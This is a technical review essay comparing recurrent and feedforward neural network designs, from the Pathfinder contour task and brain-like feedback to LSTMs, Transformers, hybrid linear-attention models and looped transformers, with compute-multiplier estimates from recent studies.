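ImageNet may be a poor test of lateral connections, because a texture or a small part is often enough to identify an object. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used a task called Pathfinder that depends on linking distant parts of an image. Each picture contains two long, curved, dashed paths and many shorter ones. Two white circles mark either the two ends of one path or one end of each, and the network has to determine whether a path connects them. The paths had 6, 9 or 14 dashes, with a million pictures for each length.

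Linsley and colleagues built a recurrent layer based on a model of visual cortex. At each step, lateral connections first inhibit the layer's activity and then excite it. Together, inhibition and excitation can strengthen dashes that form a path and suppress the clutter around them. A network with just one such layer solved all three versions almost perfectly. It needed four steps for paths of 6 dashes, six steps for 9 dashes and eight steps for 14 dashes, which suggests that activity spread along the path.

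Small feedforward networks did much worse, even with up to ten times as many weights. Networks with one layer in place of the recurrent one did no better than chance on the two longer versions. Of the networks with five layers in its place, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving the longest version. Some of the small networks also used an operation that lets distant positions influence each other directly, much as attention does in a Transformer, but it made no noticeable difference.

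But large feedforward networks could solve the task. The 152-layer ResNet succeeded with nearly 1,000 times as many weights as the recurrent network. Three networks designed to label every pixel of an image also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many. One of these, U-Net, learned almost as quickly as the recurrent network. This comparison predates vision transformers, so it doesn't show how well they handle contours.

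Even so, Pathfinder is the task here that most clearly favors loops, because the network can reuse one stored rule for joining dashes along the whole path. But the networks differ less in computation than in number of weights. The recurrent layer's main filters contain about 73,000 distinct weights, and over eight steps the network uses each of them about 31 times at every position in the image, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer uses each weight once per position.

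Pathfinder may not need a step-by-step process. According to *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, a network can solve it in parallel by detecting dashes that line up. Tracing a single continuous curve among others does require a step-by-step process. Large feedforward networks' success on Pathfinder therefore doesn't show that they would do equally well at curve tracing, where the theoretical case for recurrent connections is stronger.

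### Feedback wired like the brain's

Most of these networks have only lateral connections, though the most obvious difference between a CNN's wiring and the cortex's is that a CNN lacks feedback between areas. In cortex, feedback mainly adjusts the activity of neurons that already receive forward input. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* built this kind of feedback into small networks with four visual areas and three auditory ones. Feedback multiplied a unit's forward activity, so it could strengthen a response but not start one.

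The researchers used anatomical data from people to decide which connections between areas should be forward and which feedback. In the resulting "brainlike" network, visual areas sent forward signals to auditory areas and received feedback from them. The researchers compared this network with one that had these directions reversed and three that had them set at random.

The networks had to use sounds to identify ambiguous images and ignore misleading sounds when the image was clear. The brainlike network quickly learned to ignore misleading sounds but was slower to use helpful ones. The reversed network was exceptionally good at using helpful sounds. When the image was ambiguous and the sound didn't match it, the brainlike network tended to follow the image from the start of training. People show a similar visual bias.

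The brainlike network was better than most of the others at using a picture as a clue to identify sounds. It took longer to learn from clear sounds alone, but eventually did just as well. Most of the networks improved on the tasks they had done poorly on when they were given a second kind of feedback, which could also make a unit slightly easier to activate.

This demonstrates that the direction of connections changes what a network learns easily. Copying human wiring gave the network a human-like bias toward vision, which helped on some tasks and slowed learning on others, so a more brain-like network is not necessarily better. The networks had only about 280,000 weights, so it is unclear whether the effect would persist in a large model with far more data. The researchers did not test whether this kind of feedback improves the match to neural recordings.

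## From recurrent language models to the Transformer

Vision researchers started with a feedforward network and added loops, whereas language modelling moved away from loops. The Transformer, which has no loop from one word to the next, arrived in 2017 and replaced recurrent models such as the LSTM. Researchers have estimated how much computation this change saved, which gives an idea of how much a new architecture can help.

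### How an LSTM carries information forward

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. An LSTM reads the tokens in order and keeps a summary of them in a state of fixed size. In the version that Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, start from, each number c in the LSTM's memory changes like this:

c = f × c_old + (1 − f) × z

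Here z is new information from the current step, and f is a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose the text so far is "The keys on the table", and the model has to choose between "is" and "are". After "keys", c is 1, which marks a plural subject. If z is 0 and f is 0.8 for each of the next three words, c falls to 0.8³ = 0.51. A well-trained network can keep f close to 1 until the verb arrives, so c hardly fades.

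The gate depends on the current token, x, and on the network's output for the previous token, h_old. In simplified form:

f = σ(A × h_old + B × x + b)

The network learns A, B and b during training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The network can't calculate the gate for the 100th token until it has finished the 99th, which has to wait for the 98th, and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in order, and backpropagation takes another 1,000 in reverse.

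### How attention replaces the state

In a Transformer, each position in the text can draw directly on every earlier position, instead of relying on a running summary. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gets a score for each. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted average of the values at those positions.

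In the same example, the model predicts the verb from the position of "table". Suppose the query there scores 3 against "keys", 1 against "table" and 0 against "on" (ignoring the other words). The weights are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, so they are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the value is 1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else, the weighted average is 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73, which favours "are". With the same scores, the result would be the same if "keys" were 500 words back, whereas an LSTM would have to preserve the information through 500 updates.

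The queries, keys and values in a layer depend only on the output of the layer below. During training the whole text is available, so the network can process all positions in the first layer at once, then all positions in the second. A 12-layer network processes a text of 1,000 tokens by computing 12 layers in order, while a recurrent network has to go through 1,000 steps, one for each token.

The drawback of attention is the number of comparisons it requires. Each time a layer applies attention, it computes about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for one of 10,000. While generating text, the model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, whereas an LSTM's state stays the same size.

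### How much computation the Transformer saved

A compute multiplier compares two designs by how many times more computation the old one needs to match the new one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated multipliers from the published results of about 230 models. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total multiplier of about 22,000. The paper's estimate for the Transformer alone was 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

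Published models differ in many ways at once, and Ho and colleagues noted that experiments are better suited to measuring the effect of one change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments, training LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and the Transformers 1.6 to 29 million, which is tiny for a language model. The LSTMs had a single layer, because a two-layer version did worse at every size.

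They measured performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1 in 80. They then fitted a curve for each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training computation, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, shrinks as C grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so using ten times as much computation removes about 14% of the reducible loss for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer.

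The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. From these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's training computation multiplies the gap by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9. The estimates at different scales were:

| Point of comparison | Compute multiplier over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Typical training budget in 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 |
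| Typical training budget in 2023 (extrapolated, early Transformer) | 352 |

At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a multiplier of 3,360 over the LSTM. This is roughly the product of three factors: 352 from the switch to an early Transformer, 3.7 from a better way of dividing computation between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, and about 2.6 from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the switch from LSTM to Transformer makes up 72% of the progress.

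So the largest architectural gain in this analysis came from moving away from recurrence. This is some evidence against the argument that AI would advance much faster if its networks were recurrent like the brain.

#### How far to trust the larger multipliers

The 2023 figure is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so small errors in the exponents can change it greatly. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

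The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Better data and smaller improvements might explain the difference, but the older figure may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that selection bias inflated it about tenfold.

The multipliers of 7.9 and 29 are much closer to the data. They count only arithmetic operations, leaving out the time an LSTM loses by running sequentially on a parallel chip, so the Transformer's advantage in practice was probably larger than these figures suggest.

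### The smaller improvements since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues also tested several later changes to the Transformer by putting an older component back into a modern model and measuring how much more computation it needed. The model needed 1.87 times as much computation when normalisation, the step that keeps activities in a stable range, came after each block instead of before it. It needed 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding each token's position, and 1.17 times as much with an older nonlinearity. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

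The separate gains from changes since the early Transformer multiply to 3.55. But when the researchers put all the old components back at once, the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted version. The separate gains since the LSTM multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain at a loss of 5.3 was 7.9. The first shortfall explains nearly all of the second, because 21.7 × 1.33/3.55 is about 8.

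Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works less well in a modern network than in the design it came from, like a Model T engine in a modern car. Suppose a modern network needs 1 unit of computation, and putting back either of two old parts raises this to 2. Multiplying the two effects predicts that a network with both old parts would need 4 units. If the old parts work well together, it might need only 2.5, so multiplying the results of separate tests would overstate the total progress.

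The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The fitted curves gave a gain of 1.33 from the later changes and an advantage of 7.9 for the modern Transformer over the LSTM, but comparing individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9.

#### Gains that depend on scale

The early and modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later changes as scale-independent, meaning their multiplier stays about the same at any budget. The switch from LSTM to Transformer was scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that one experiment is enough to measure a scale-independent gain, but a scale-dependent one needs tests at many scales. A brain-like design that looks unimpressive in a small test could therefore be valuable in a large model, though an advantage in a small test could also disappear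 in a large one.

Forethought also questions one of the supposedly scale-independent gains. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues took a multiplier of 2 for this gain from earlier studies. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a multiplier of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with scale. If either is right, the Transformer's share of the total is somewhat smaller than 72%, though still large.

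### Whether dropping the loop was what helped

The LSTM's loop moves through a text word by word, while the loops that help a monkey recognise a difficult picture keep processing the same input. Neither the LSTM nor the standard Transformer has that second kind of loop, so we can learn very little about it by comparing them. The comparison is evidence against the broad claim that recurrent networks are better, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that AI lacks a particular kind of recurrence found in cortex.

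The two designs also differed in ways other than recurrence. The Transformers had from two layers in the narrowest model to sixteen in the widest, while the LSTM always had one. A second layer made the LSTM worse, but a deep LSTM with the shortcuts and other features of a Transformer might have behaved differently. Following earlier practice, the researchers also ran backpropagation through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, which makes connections between distant words harder to learn. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

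Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, came closer to testing the loop on its own. They took a modern Transformer and replaced attention with a simplified LSTM, keeping most of the rest of the design. When both models had about 7 billion weights and trained on the same dataset, the recurrent model reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the Transformer 9.55. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better. Each model beat the other on some standard language tests.

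The recurrent model also had a short convolution and an extra gate that the Transformer lacked, so it is hard to tell from this small difference which design is better. But an LSTM-like network can evidently perform about as well as a Transformer at this size. Much of the original LSTM's disadvantage may therefore have come from other parts of its design and from the difficulty of training it at scale.

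### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Danieli and colleagues could train such a large recurrent network because they found a way to avoid processing the text one token at a time. Their method builds on a property of linear recurrences, in which each new state is a weighted sum of the previous state and the input.

The toy unit that halves its old state and adds the input is linear. Its first two steps are

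s₁ = ½s₀ + x₁

s₂ = ½s₁ + x₂ = ¼s₀ + (½x₁ + x₂)

The second line gives s₂ directly from s₀, so the two steps have become one step of the same form. A computer can combine all the steps in pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 steps take about ten rounds. The weights can depend on the current input but, unlike in an LSTM, not on the old state.

For the nonlinear LSTM, Danieli and colleagues start by guessing the state at every position. They approximate the errors in the guess with a linear recurrence, solve that in parallel, and correct all the states together. Three rounds of correction were enough for their networks, and the method was up to 665 times faster than processing the tokens in order. To keep the computation manageable, they had to simplify the LSTM so that each component of its state depends on its own past and not on the other components.

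Most modern recurrent language models use linear recurrences from the start. They include state-space models such as Mamba, and linear-attention models, which store the text so far in a fixed-size table of numbers instead of keeping every key and value. Mamba2 had the best perplexity in the Apple comparison, at 8.62.

#### A larger comparison with Transformers

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that can train in parallel. Their 672 training runs used models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every compute budget they tested, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer.

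The recurrent operation takes less compute than attention, so the same amount of compute can train a larger network. This advantage grew with the length of the training texts, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length. The scaling exponents hardly differed, unlike in the older comparison. At the usual ratio of data to model size, they were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These are not comparable with the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues, who first subtracted 1.9 from the loss. The Transformer's advantage over the old LSTM grew with training compute, but there is no sign here that the recurrent network's advantage does the same.

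Beck and colleagues all work at the university group or the company that developed xLSTM. Their Transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design, without mixture of experts. They compared the models' training loss and speed, but not how well the models performed tasks.

### Combining recurrence with attention

A low average loss can hide a specific weakness. A state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so purely recurrent models tend to be poor at looking up an exact item from earlier in the text. Transformers are good at this, but they struggle to track something that changes many times, such as which cup a ball is under as the cups are swapped.

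*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with small models trained on short pieces of code. The recurrent model used Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the hybrid combined Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a series of updates | Accuracy falls quickly as the series gets longer | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
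| Look up one entry in a long list | Nearly perfect | 83% with 64 entries, 68% with 128 | Perfect |
| Follow updates to find which entry to look up | Accuracy falls as the task gets harder | Accuracy falls as the task gets harder | Nearly perfect |

When the researchers allowed updates to multiply part of the state only by positive numbers, the recurrent model could no longer follow long series reliably. Allowing negative multipliers too lets updates flip a stored value from 1 to −1 and back, which helps the model keep track of things that switch.

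Merrill and colleagues then trained a full-size hybrid with 7 billion weights and compared it with Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size trained with largely the same recipe. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers use attention limited to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in those layers and keeps full attention in the rest.

The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% less computation, a multiplier of about 1.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it needed 49% less, a multiplier of about 2. It was worse at coding after the main phase of training (17.1 compared with 19.6), but slightly better after a further phase on selected data. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method of adapting to long texts.

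Smaller experiments with tighter controls suggest that the hybrid needs about 1.3 times less training data at 1 billion weights, and a projected 1.9 times less at 70 billion. But the scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable, and the uncertainty range for the projected losses at 10²² FLOP included no difference. The evidence is therefore stronger for the saving at 7 billion weights than for its growth with size.

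Several recent models use similar designs. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. The remaining layers use either linear attention, which is recurrent, or attention limited to nearby tokens, which isn't. Qwen3.5, for example, uses a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. One practical reason for these designs is that they need less memory. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that a standard attention layer has to store 268 million numbers, and a Gated DeltaNet layer about half a million.

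Recurrence has thus returned to language models in a form that engineers simplified to suit parallel chips, usually alongside attention. The loop still runs from token to token, as in the LSTM, rather than over depth, as in a looped transformer.

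## Transformers that reuse their layers in a loop

A looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times in one pass, resembles cortex more than an LSTM does, so it is a more direct test of whether a better architecture would speed up AI. In 2026, several groups measured how much training computation this looping saves. When the models had plenty of new text to train on, the results ranged from a clear loss to a modest saving, and the largest saving came from a network that doesn't reuse its weights.

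### How the loop works

The usual design has a few opening layers, a shared block that runs r times, and a few closing layers that make the prediction. Here is an ordinary Transformer with 20 layers next to one that runs its middle block four times:

```
ordinary   1 2 3 4 5 6 ... 19 20
looped     1 2 [3 4 5 6] [3 4 5 6] [3 4 5 6] [3 4 5 6] 7 8
```

Both run 20 layers for each token, but the looped network stores only eight.

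Before each pass, the network usually mixes the output of the opening layers back into the input of the shared block, so the original text stays available. When Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) left this step out in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, their network failed to train.

Loops can also become unstable. The toy unit from earlier settles towards 2, but if it multiplied its old state by 1.1 instead of 0.5, it would reach about 36 after 16 steps and keep growing. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, found the same problem in looped transformers. Part of each pass multiplies the old state by a set of learned numbers, and in the training runs that failed, the overall multiplier had reached 1 or more. Their network keeps this multiplier below 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the earlier design did so only at the lowest.

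### Written reasoning is also a loop

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each word it writes becomes part of its input, so the model as a whole already has a loop even if its layers don't.

The loop through written tokens carries much less information from one step to the next than a looped transformer does. In an ordinary Transformer, results only move up through the layers, so the written token is the only way to get information from the top layer back to the bottom one. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, whereas a looped transformer passes on hundreds or thousands of numbers at every position.

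Written reasoning also lets the model write ten words for an easy question and ten thousand for a hard one, and people can read what it wrote. A loop over depth leaves no such record. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (September 2026), Raschka discussed rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design and hides its reasoning, and questioned whether the two are related.

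The original argument was about networks in which signals only travel forwards. That describes a single pass through a Transformer, but not a model that takes its own written reasoning as input.

### How much a repeat is worth

Two earlier looped models, Huginn and Ouro, have up to about 3 billion weights and often match much larger ordinary Transformers, according to Schwethelm and colleagues. But this comparison has the same problem as many in computer vision, because the loop saves weights but not computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calculates that training a model like Ouro, which runs all its layers four times, takes about four times as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with the same number of weights.

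The same applies to the main comparison by Prairie and colleagues. Their looped model with 1.3 billion weights scored 2.99 points higher than an ordinary Transformer on CORE, a collection of language tests. Both models had the same number of weights and the same training text, so the looped model used more computation. The result is useful to someone who wants the best model that fits in a phone's memory, but it doesn't show that looping reduces the computation needed for training.

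Schwethelm and colleagues made the computation equal instead. They trained 116 networks that each ran 20 layers per token, with the middle block running one, two, four or eight times. More loops therefore meant fewer stored layers. They fitted one formula to all the results:

loss = E + A × (N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_once is the number of weights in the opening and closing layers, N_loop is the number in the shared block, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

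The exponent of 0.46 measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding a new one. An exponent of 1 would mean that running a block four times is as good as having four separate blocks, and 0 would mean that repeating it does nothing. The 95% range was 0.41 to 0.53, so repeating a block clearly helps, but clearly less than adding new ones.

#### A worked example

An ordinary Transformer with 20 layers of 50 million weights each has 1 billion weights. The version that runs its middle block four times stores eight layers, which is 400 million weights, or about 410 million including the part that mixes the input back in.

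Four of the eight stored layers run once, and the other four run four times. Each repeated layer is equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.89, ordinary layers, so the four together are equivalent to about 7.6. Adding the four that run once gives 11.6 layers, so the looped network should match an ordinary one with about 580 million weights trained on the same text.

The looped network still runs 20 layers for every token, so training it takes as much compute as training the network with 1 billion weights. Looping improves the network about as much as adding 170 million weights would, but it uses as much extra compute as adding about 590 million.

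A company would also choose the best balance between model size and amount of training text for each design. With that balance, at the main experiment's largest budget of about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best ordinary network reached a loss of 2.311 and the best network with four loops reached 2.362. The looped network therefore gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. On the fitted curve for ordinary networks, that gap corresponds to a roughly 1.7-fold difference in computation. The gap was similar (0.061) in a pair of networks trained with about 20 times more computation, so there is no sign that scale removes it.

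#### Improving the loop

How much a repeat helps also depends on how the network passes information between loops. When Schwethelm and colleagues let the network carry two parallel copies of its state and mix them after each pass, the exponent rose from 0.45 to 0.65 (the baseline here comes from only the smaller budgets). A network with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. But they didn't make a similar change to the ordinary network, which might have helped it too.

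They also tested a common way to save computation, running backpropagation through only the last half of the loops. They used the saved computation to train on more text, so the loss improved, but the exponent fell to 0.38. The early loops were probably learning less. An improvement in a looped model's loss can therefore come from a training method that uses less computation rather than from a better loop.

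Looping saves memory. In one example, four loops reduced the memory for the weights from 2.55 to 1.21 gigabytes, with about the same computation per token. But a looped model generates text more slowly than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, because each token has to go through all the loops in order. *LoopD* (Liu, 2026) reduces this delay by using a single loop to draft several tokens at once and the full model to check them. This made the smaller Ouro model up to 5.76 times faster without changing its output.

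### Replacing the lost weights

The networks in the worked example differed in the number of weights as well as in looping. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, argues that the difference in the number of weights could explain why looping did worse. It tested looping without reducing the number of weights.

This is possible with a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, eight in this case. Adding experts therefore adds weights but little computation.

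In one pair of models, the ordinary network had 12 layers, each 1,280 units wide with 192 experts. The looped one ran its middle six layers twice, so it ran 18 layers in total. Computation grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width. To compensate for the extra layers, the researchers reduced the width to 1,056:

12 × 1,280² ≈ 19.7 million

18 × 1,056² ≈ 20.1 million

Narrower layers have smaller experts, which would have left the network with fewer weights, so the researchers raised the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288. The two networks ended up with 3.87 and 3.89 billion weights, and their actual computation differed by 2.9%. The researchers also adjusted the attention layers, which kept the two networks' memory for earlier tokens within 4% of each other.

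The looped network now did better. The researchers repeated the comparison with networks of up to 54 billion weights and fitted a separate curve for each design. At 10²⁰ FLOP, looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of the training computation, depending on what share of the weights each token used. At 10²¹ FLOP it saved 14.7% to 18.0%, a compute multiplier of about 1.2.

The saving seems to grow with scale, but the estimates are uncertain. The 18.0% figure has a 95% range of 8% to 28%. At 10²² FLOP, beyond the scale of the experiments, the projected saving is around 20% to 24%, but two of the three ranges include zero.

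#### Why the loop might help here

An ordinary network with 18 separate, narrower layers did worse than the one with 12 (a loss of 1.954 compared with 1.945). The looped network reached 1.926, so running more layers wasn't enough on its own to produce the gain. Three or four passes did slightly worse than two, because the network had to be even narrower to offset the extra computation.

A mixture-of-experts loop can also apply different experts to a token on each pass. In the models with the most experts, typically only two or three of a token's eight experts were used again on the second pass. Much of the loop's benefit might therefore come from sharing a large pool of experts more widely rather than from repetition itself.

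A study at Meta supports this explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) varied the number of loops and the number of experts. Each extra loop helped less than the last, and the benefit approached a ceiling that was higher with more experts.

They also tested whether a formula with no ceiling, like r^0.46, could predict the loss with more loops. They fitted several formulas to ordinary looped models with up to eight loops, then predicted the loss with 16. The typical error was 0.031 for the formula without a ceiling and 0.009 for one with a ceiling. The worked example is therefore less reliable for 40 loops than for four.

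### Making the network deeper during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, separated looping from two other changes that often come with it. One is what they call a boundary operator, a small operation between blocks that rescales the activity to a standard size and adds the output of the opening layers. The other is growth, where the network runs its middle block more times later in training than at the start.

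They chose the training settings separately for each design and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the multipliers over a standard Transformer were:

| Design | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Boundary operator, no loop | 1.25 |
| Two passes throughout, shared weights | about 1.26 |
| Two passes throughout, separate weights | 1.34 |
| Two passes growing to four, shared weights | 1.36 |
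| Two passes growing to four, separate weights | 1.55 |

(The 1.26 follows from their statement that separate weights were 1.06 times as efficient as shared ones.)

A fixed loop therefore added almost nothing beyond the boundary operator, which engineers can also use in networks without loops. Adding passes during training helped more. The network started with two passes through the middle block and switched to four between half and four fifths of the way through training. With separate weights, the switch involved copying the trained blocks and then training the copies independently, so the best design in the table is an ordinary deep network that gains layers during training.

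Chen and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple patterns first and don't need all their layers until later in training. A fixed-depth network runs all of them from the start.

Growth also improved the scaling exponent, so its advantage increased with the compute budget. With separate weights, the multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰. The researchers then trained a model with 7.4 billion weights using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times more than any run used to fit the curve. It did slightly better than predicted, which put the multiplier at about 1.8. They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is about 8,000 times the compute of this run.

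Sharing weights, by contrast, made the growing network about 1.14 to 1.16 times less efficient at both ends of the tested range, so the loss in efficiency was roughly constant. If this continues, a larger budget won't make weight sharing worthwhile when there is enough memory and fresh text.

#### When training text is scarce

The result changed when Chen and colleagues trained networks with ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Large networks then overfit, meaning they learned details of the training text that don't help with new text.

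In this setting, the best number of loops rose with the computation budget, from about one at the smallest to about seven at the largest. Networks with loops matched the best loss of networks without them using 2.2 times less computation, even though the researchers had tuned the usual protection against overfitting separately for each size of network without loops. Adding separate copies of the block instead of looping it didn't give the same advantage.

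The likely reason is that overfitting depends mainly on how many weights a network stores, so a loop can add processing without adding much capacity to memorise the text. This fits CORnet-S's lead in vision when training images were scarce. The loop got more out of the same text, which is also the best evidence here for the original complaint that AI uses data inefficiently.

But 100 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions that companies use. Chen and colleagues argue that the result will become more important because computing power is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text. The result would matter less if companies could generate good training text or collect more of it.

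Looping can also reduce the amount of training text a model needs when none of the text is repeated. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports that an ordinary model needed 1.7 times as much training text as a looped model with 700 million weights to reach the same loss. This figure doesn't count the computation for the extra loops, so it can't be compared directly with the multipliers above.

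### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers kept equal. A transformer that loops through its layers four times can't match an ordinary network in computation, number of weights and shape all at once, so at least one of these has to differ.

| Study | Kept equal | What changed with looping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie and colleagues | Weights and training text | More computation | Better |
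| Schwethelm and colleagues | Computation and layers run per token | Fewer weights | Worse |
| *SMELT* | Computation per token, weights, memory and training text | Narrower layers with more experts | Slightly better |
| Chen and colleagues, fresh text | Total training computation | Layers run, size and settings | Better than a standard Transformer, worse than the same design with separate weights |

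The results in the second and fourth rows are more similar than they look. In both studies, separate weights beat shared ones when both networks do the same operations, as Spoerer and colleagues also found in vision. The studies differ in the size of the penalty for sharing. For two loops, Schwethelm and colleagues measured a gap worth roughly a third more computation, while Chen and colleagues found a difference of 6% to 8%.

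Part of this may come from how much of the network repeats. With two loops, eight of the 20 layers that Schwethelm and colleagues ran were repeats. Chen and colleagues repeated a smaller share of their eight-layer network, with three repeats among the 11 layers they ran.

Schwethelm and colleagues also gave their looped networks, but not their standard ones, a way to add the input back in, which if anything should have favoured looping. Chen and colleagues tested a similar operation separately and found that it accounted for nearly all the gain from a fixed loop. They also found that its effect on the scaling exponent disappeared when they reused the standard Transformer's training settings, so a comparison with poorly chosen settings could miss a real improvement.

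The harder disagreement is about whether the benefit of a loop grows with scale. In *SMELT*, the looped models had a slightly better scaling exponent (0.250 compared with 0.237), while Chen and colleagues found that sharing weights alone didn't improve the exponent. *SMELT*'s mixture-of-experts design could explain the difference, since its second pass can use different weights. If forcing each token to use the same experts on both passes removed the advantage, the wider choice of experts would be the likely cause.

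### Which abilities improve

People commonly expect loops to help with reasoning, which takes several steps, but not with remembering facts, which the network has to store in its weights.

Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion weights and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using about the same total computation for each. With four loops, the smaller model averaged 36.5% on two reasoning tests, compared with 36.4% for the larger one. But it correctly answered only 27.1% of the questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the larger model answered 39.8%. Over all 14 tests, the smaller model averaged 46.7% and the larger one 50.2%.

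The looped model was also trained on less text, around 3 trillion tokens compared with 6 trillion. Its weaker knowledge could come from this as well as from having fewer weights.

Schwethelm and colleagues also found that ordinary networks were best at recalling facts at every budget. Networks with two or four loops were about as good as ordinary ones at answering questions from a passage in the prompt. The study found no reliable difference on arithmetic word problems or simple reasoning puzzles, but the networks were small and scores varied a lot between training runs. It therefore gives much less support than the Meta study to the claim that loops help with reasoning.

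The loss of factual knowledge disappeared when looped and unlooped models had the same number of weights. In *SMELT*, the looped models did better on every kind of text, including text meant to test knowledge. The estimated saving in computation was 20.4% for code, 16.6% for mathematics and science, and 14.9% for knowledge. This suggests that looped models lose factual knowledge because they usually have fewer weights, not because looping interferes with memory.

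#### Learning from examples in the prompt

The looped models in *SMELT* were also better at using examples. Over 16 tests, they led the ordinary models by 0.9 percentage points without examples in the prompt, and by 1.9 points with one. When completing a sequence of brackets, both kinds of model scored almost zero without examples. With 32 examples, the looped model reached 29.8% and the ordinary one 26.4%.

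The researchers compared the passes of a looped model by examining the attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) that mattered most for the bracket task. On the first pass, the head put 60% of its attention on the token that marks the start of the text, which carries no information about the brackets, and 24% on the answers in the examples. On the second pass, it put 2% on the start token and 85% on the answers.

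This recurrence looks useful because the first pass works out enough about the problem for the second to find the relevant example. Feedback in cortex may similarly help interpret an image using an earlier guess, although that feedback comes from a higher area, while the loop sends information through the same layers again. An ordinary network could do something similar with a later layer, so the attention pattern doesn't show that the loop is necessary.

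Beyond a certain point, a trained model gains little or nothing from more loops. The average score of the model at Meta rose from 36.6% with one loop to 46.0% with three, but only to 46.9% with five. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, the gains in Prairie and colleagues' experiments levelled off near the average number of loops used in training. Ouro's developers reported no benefit from running it for more loops than in training.

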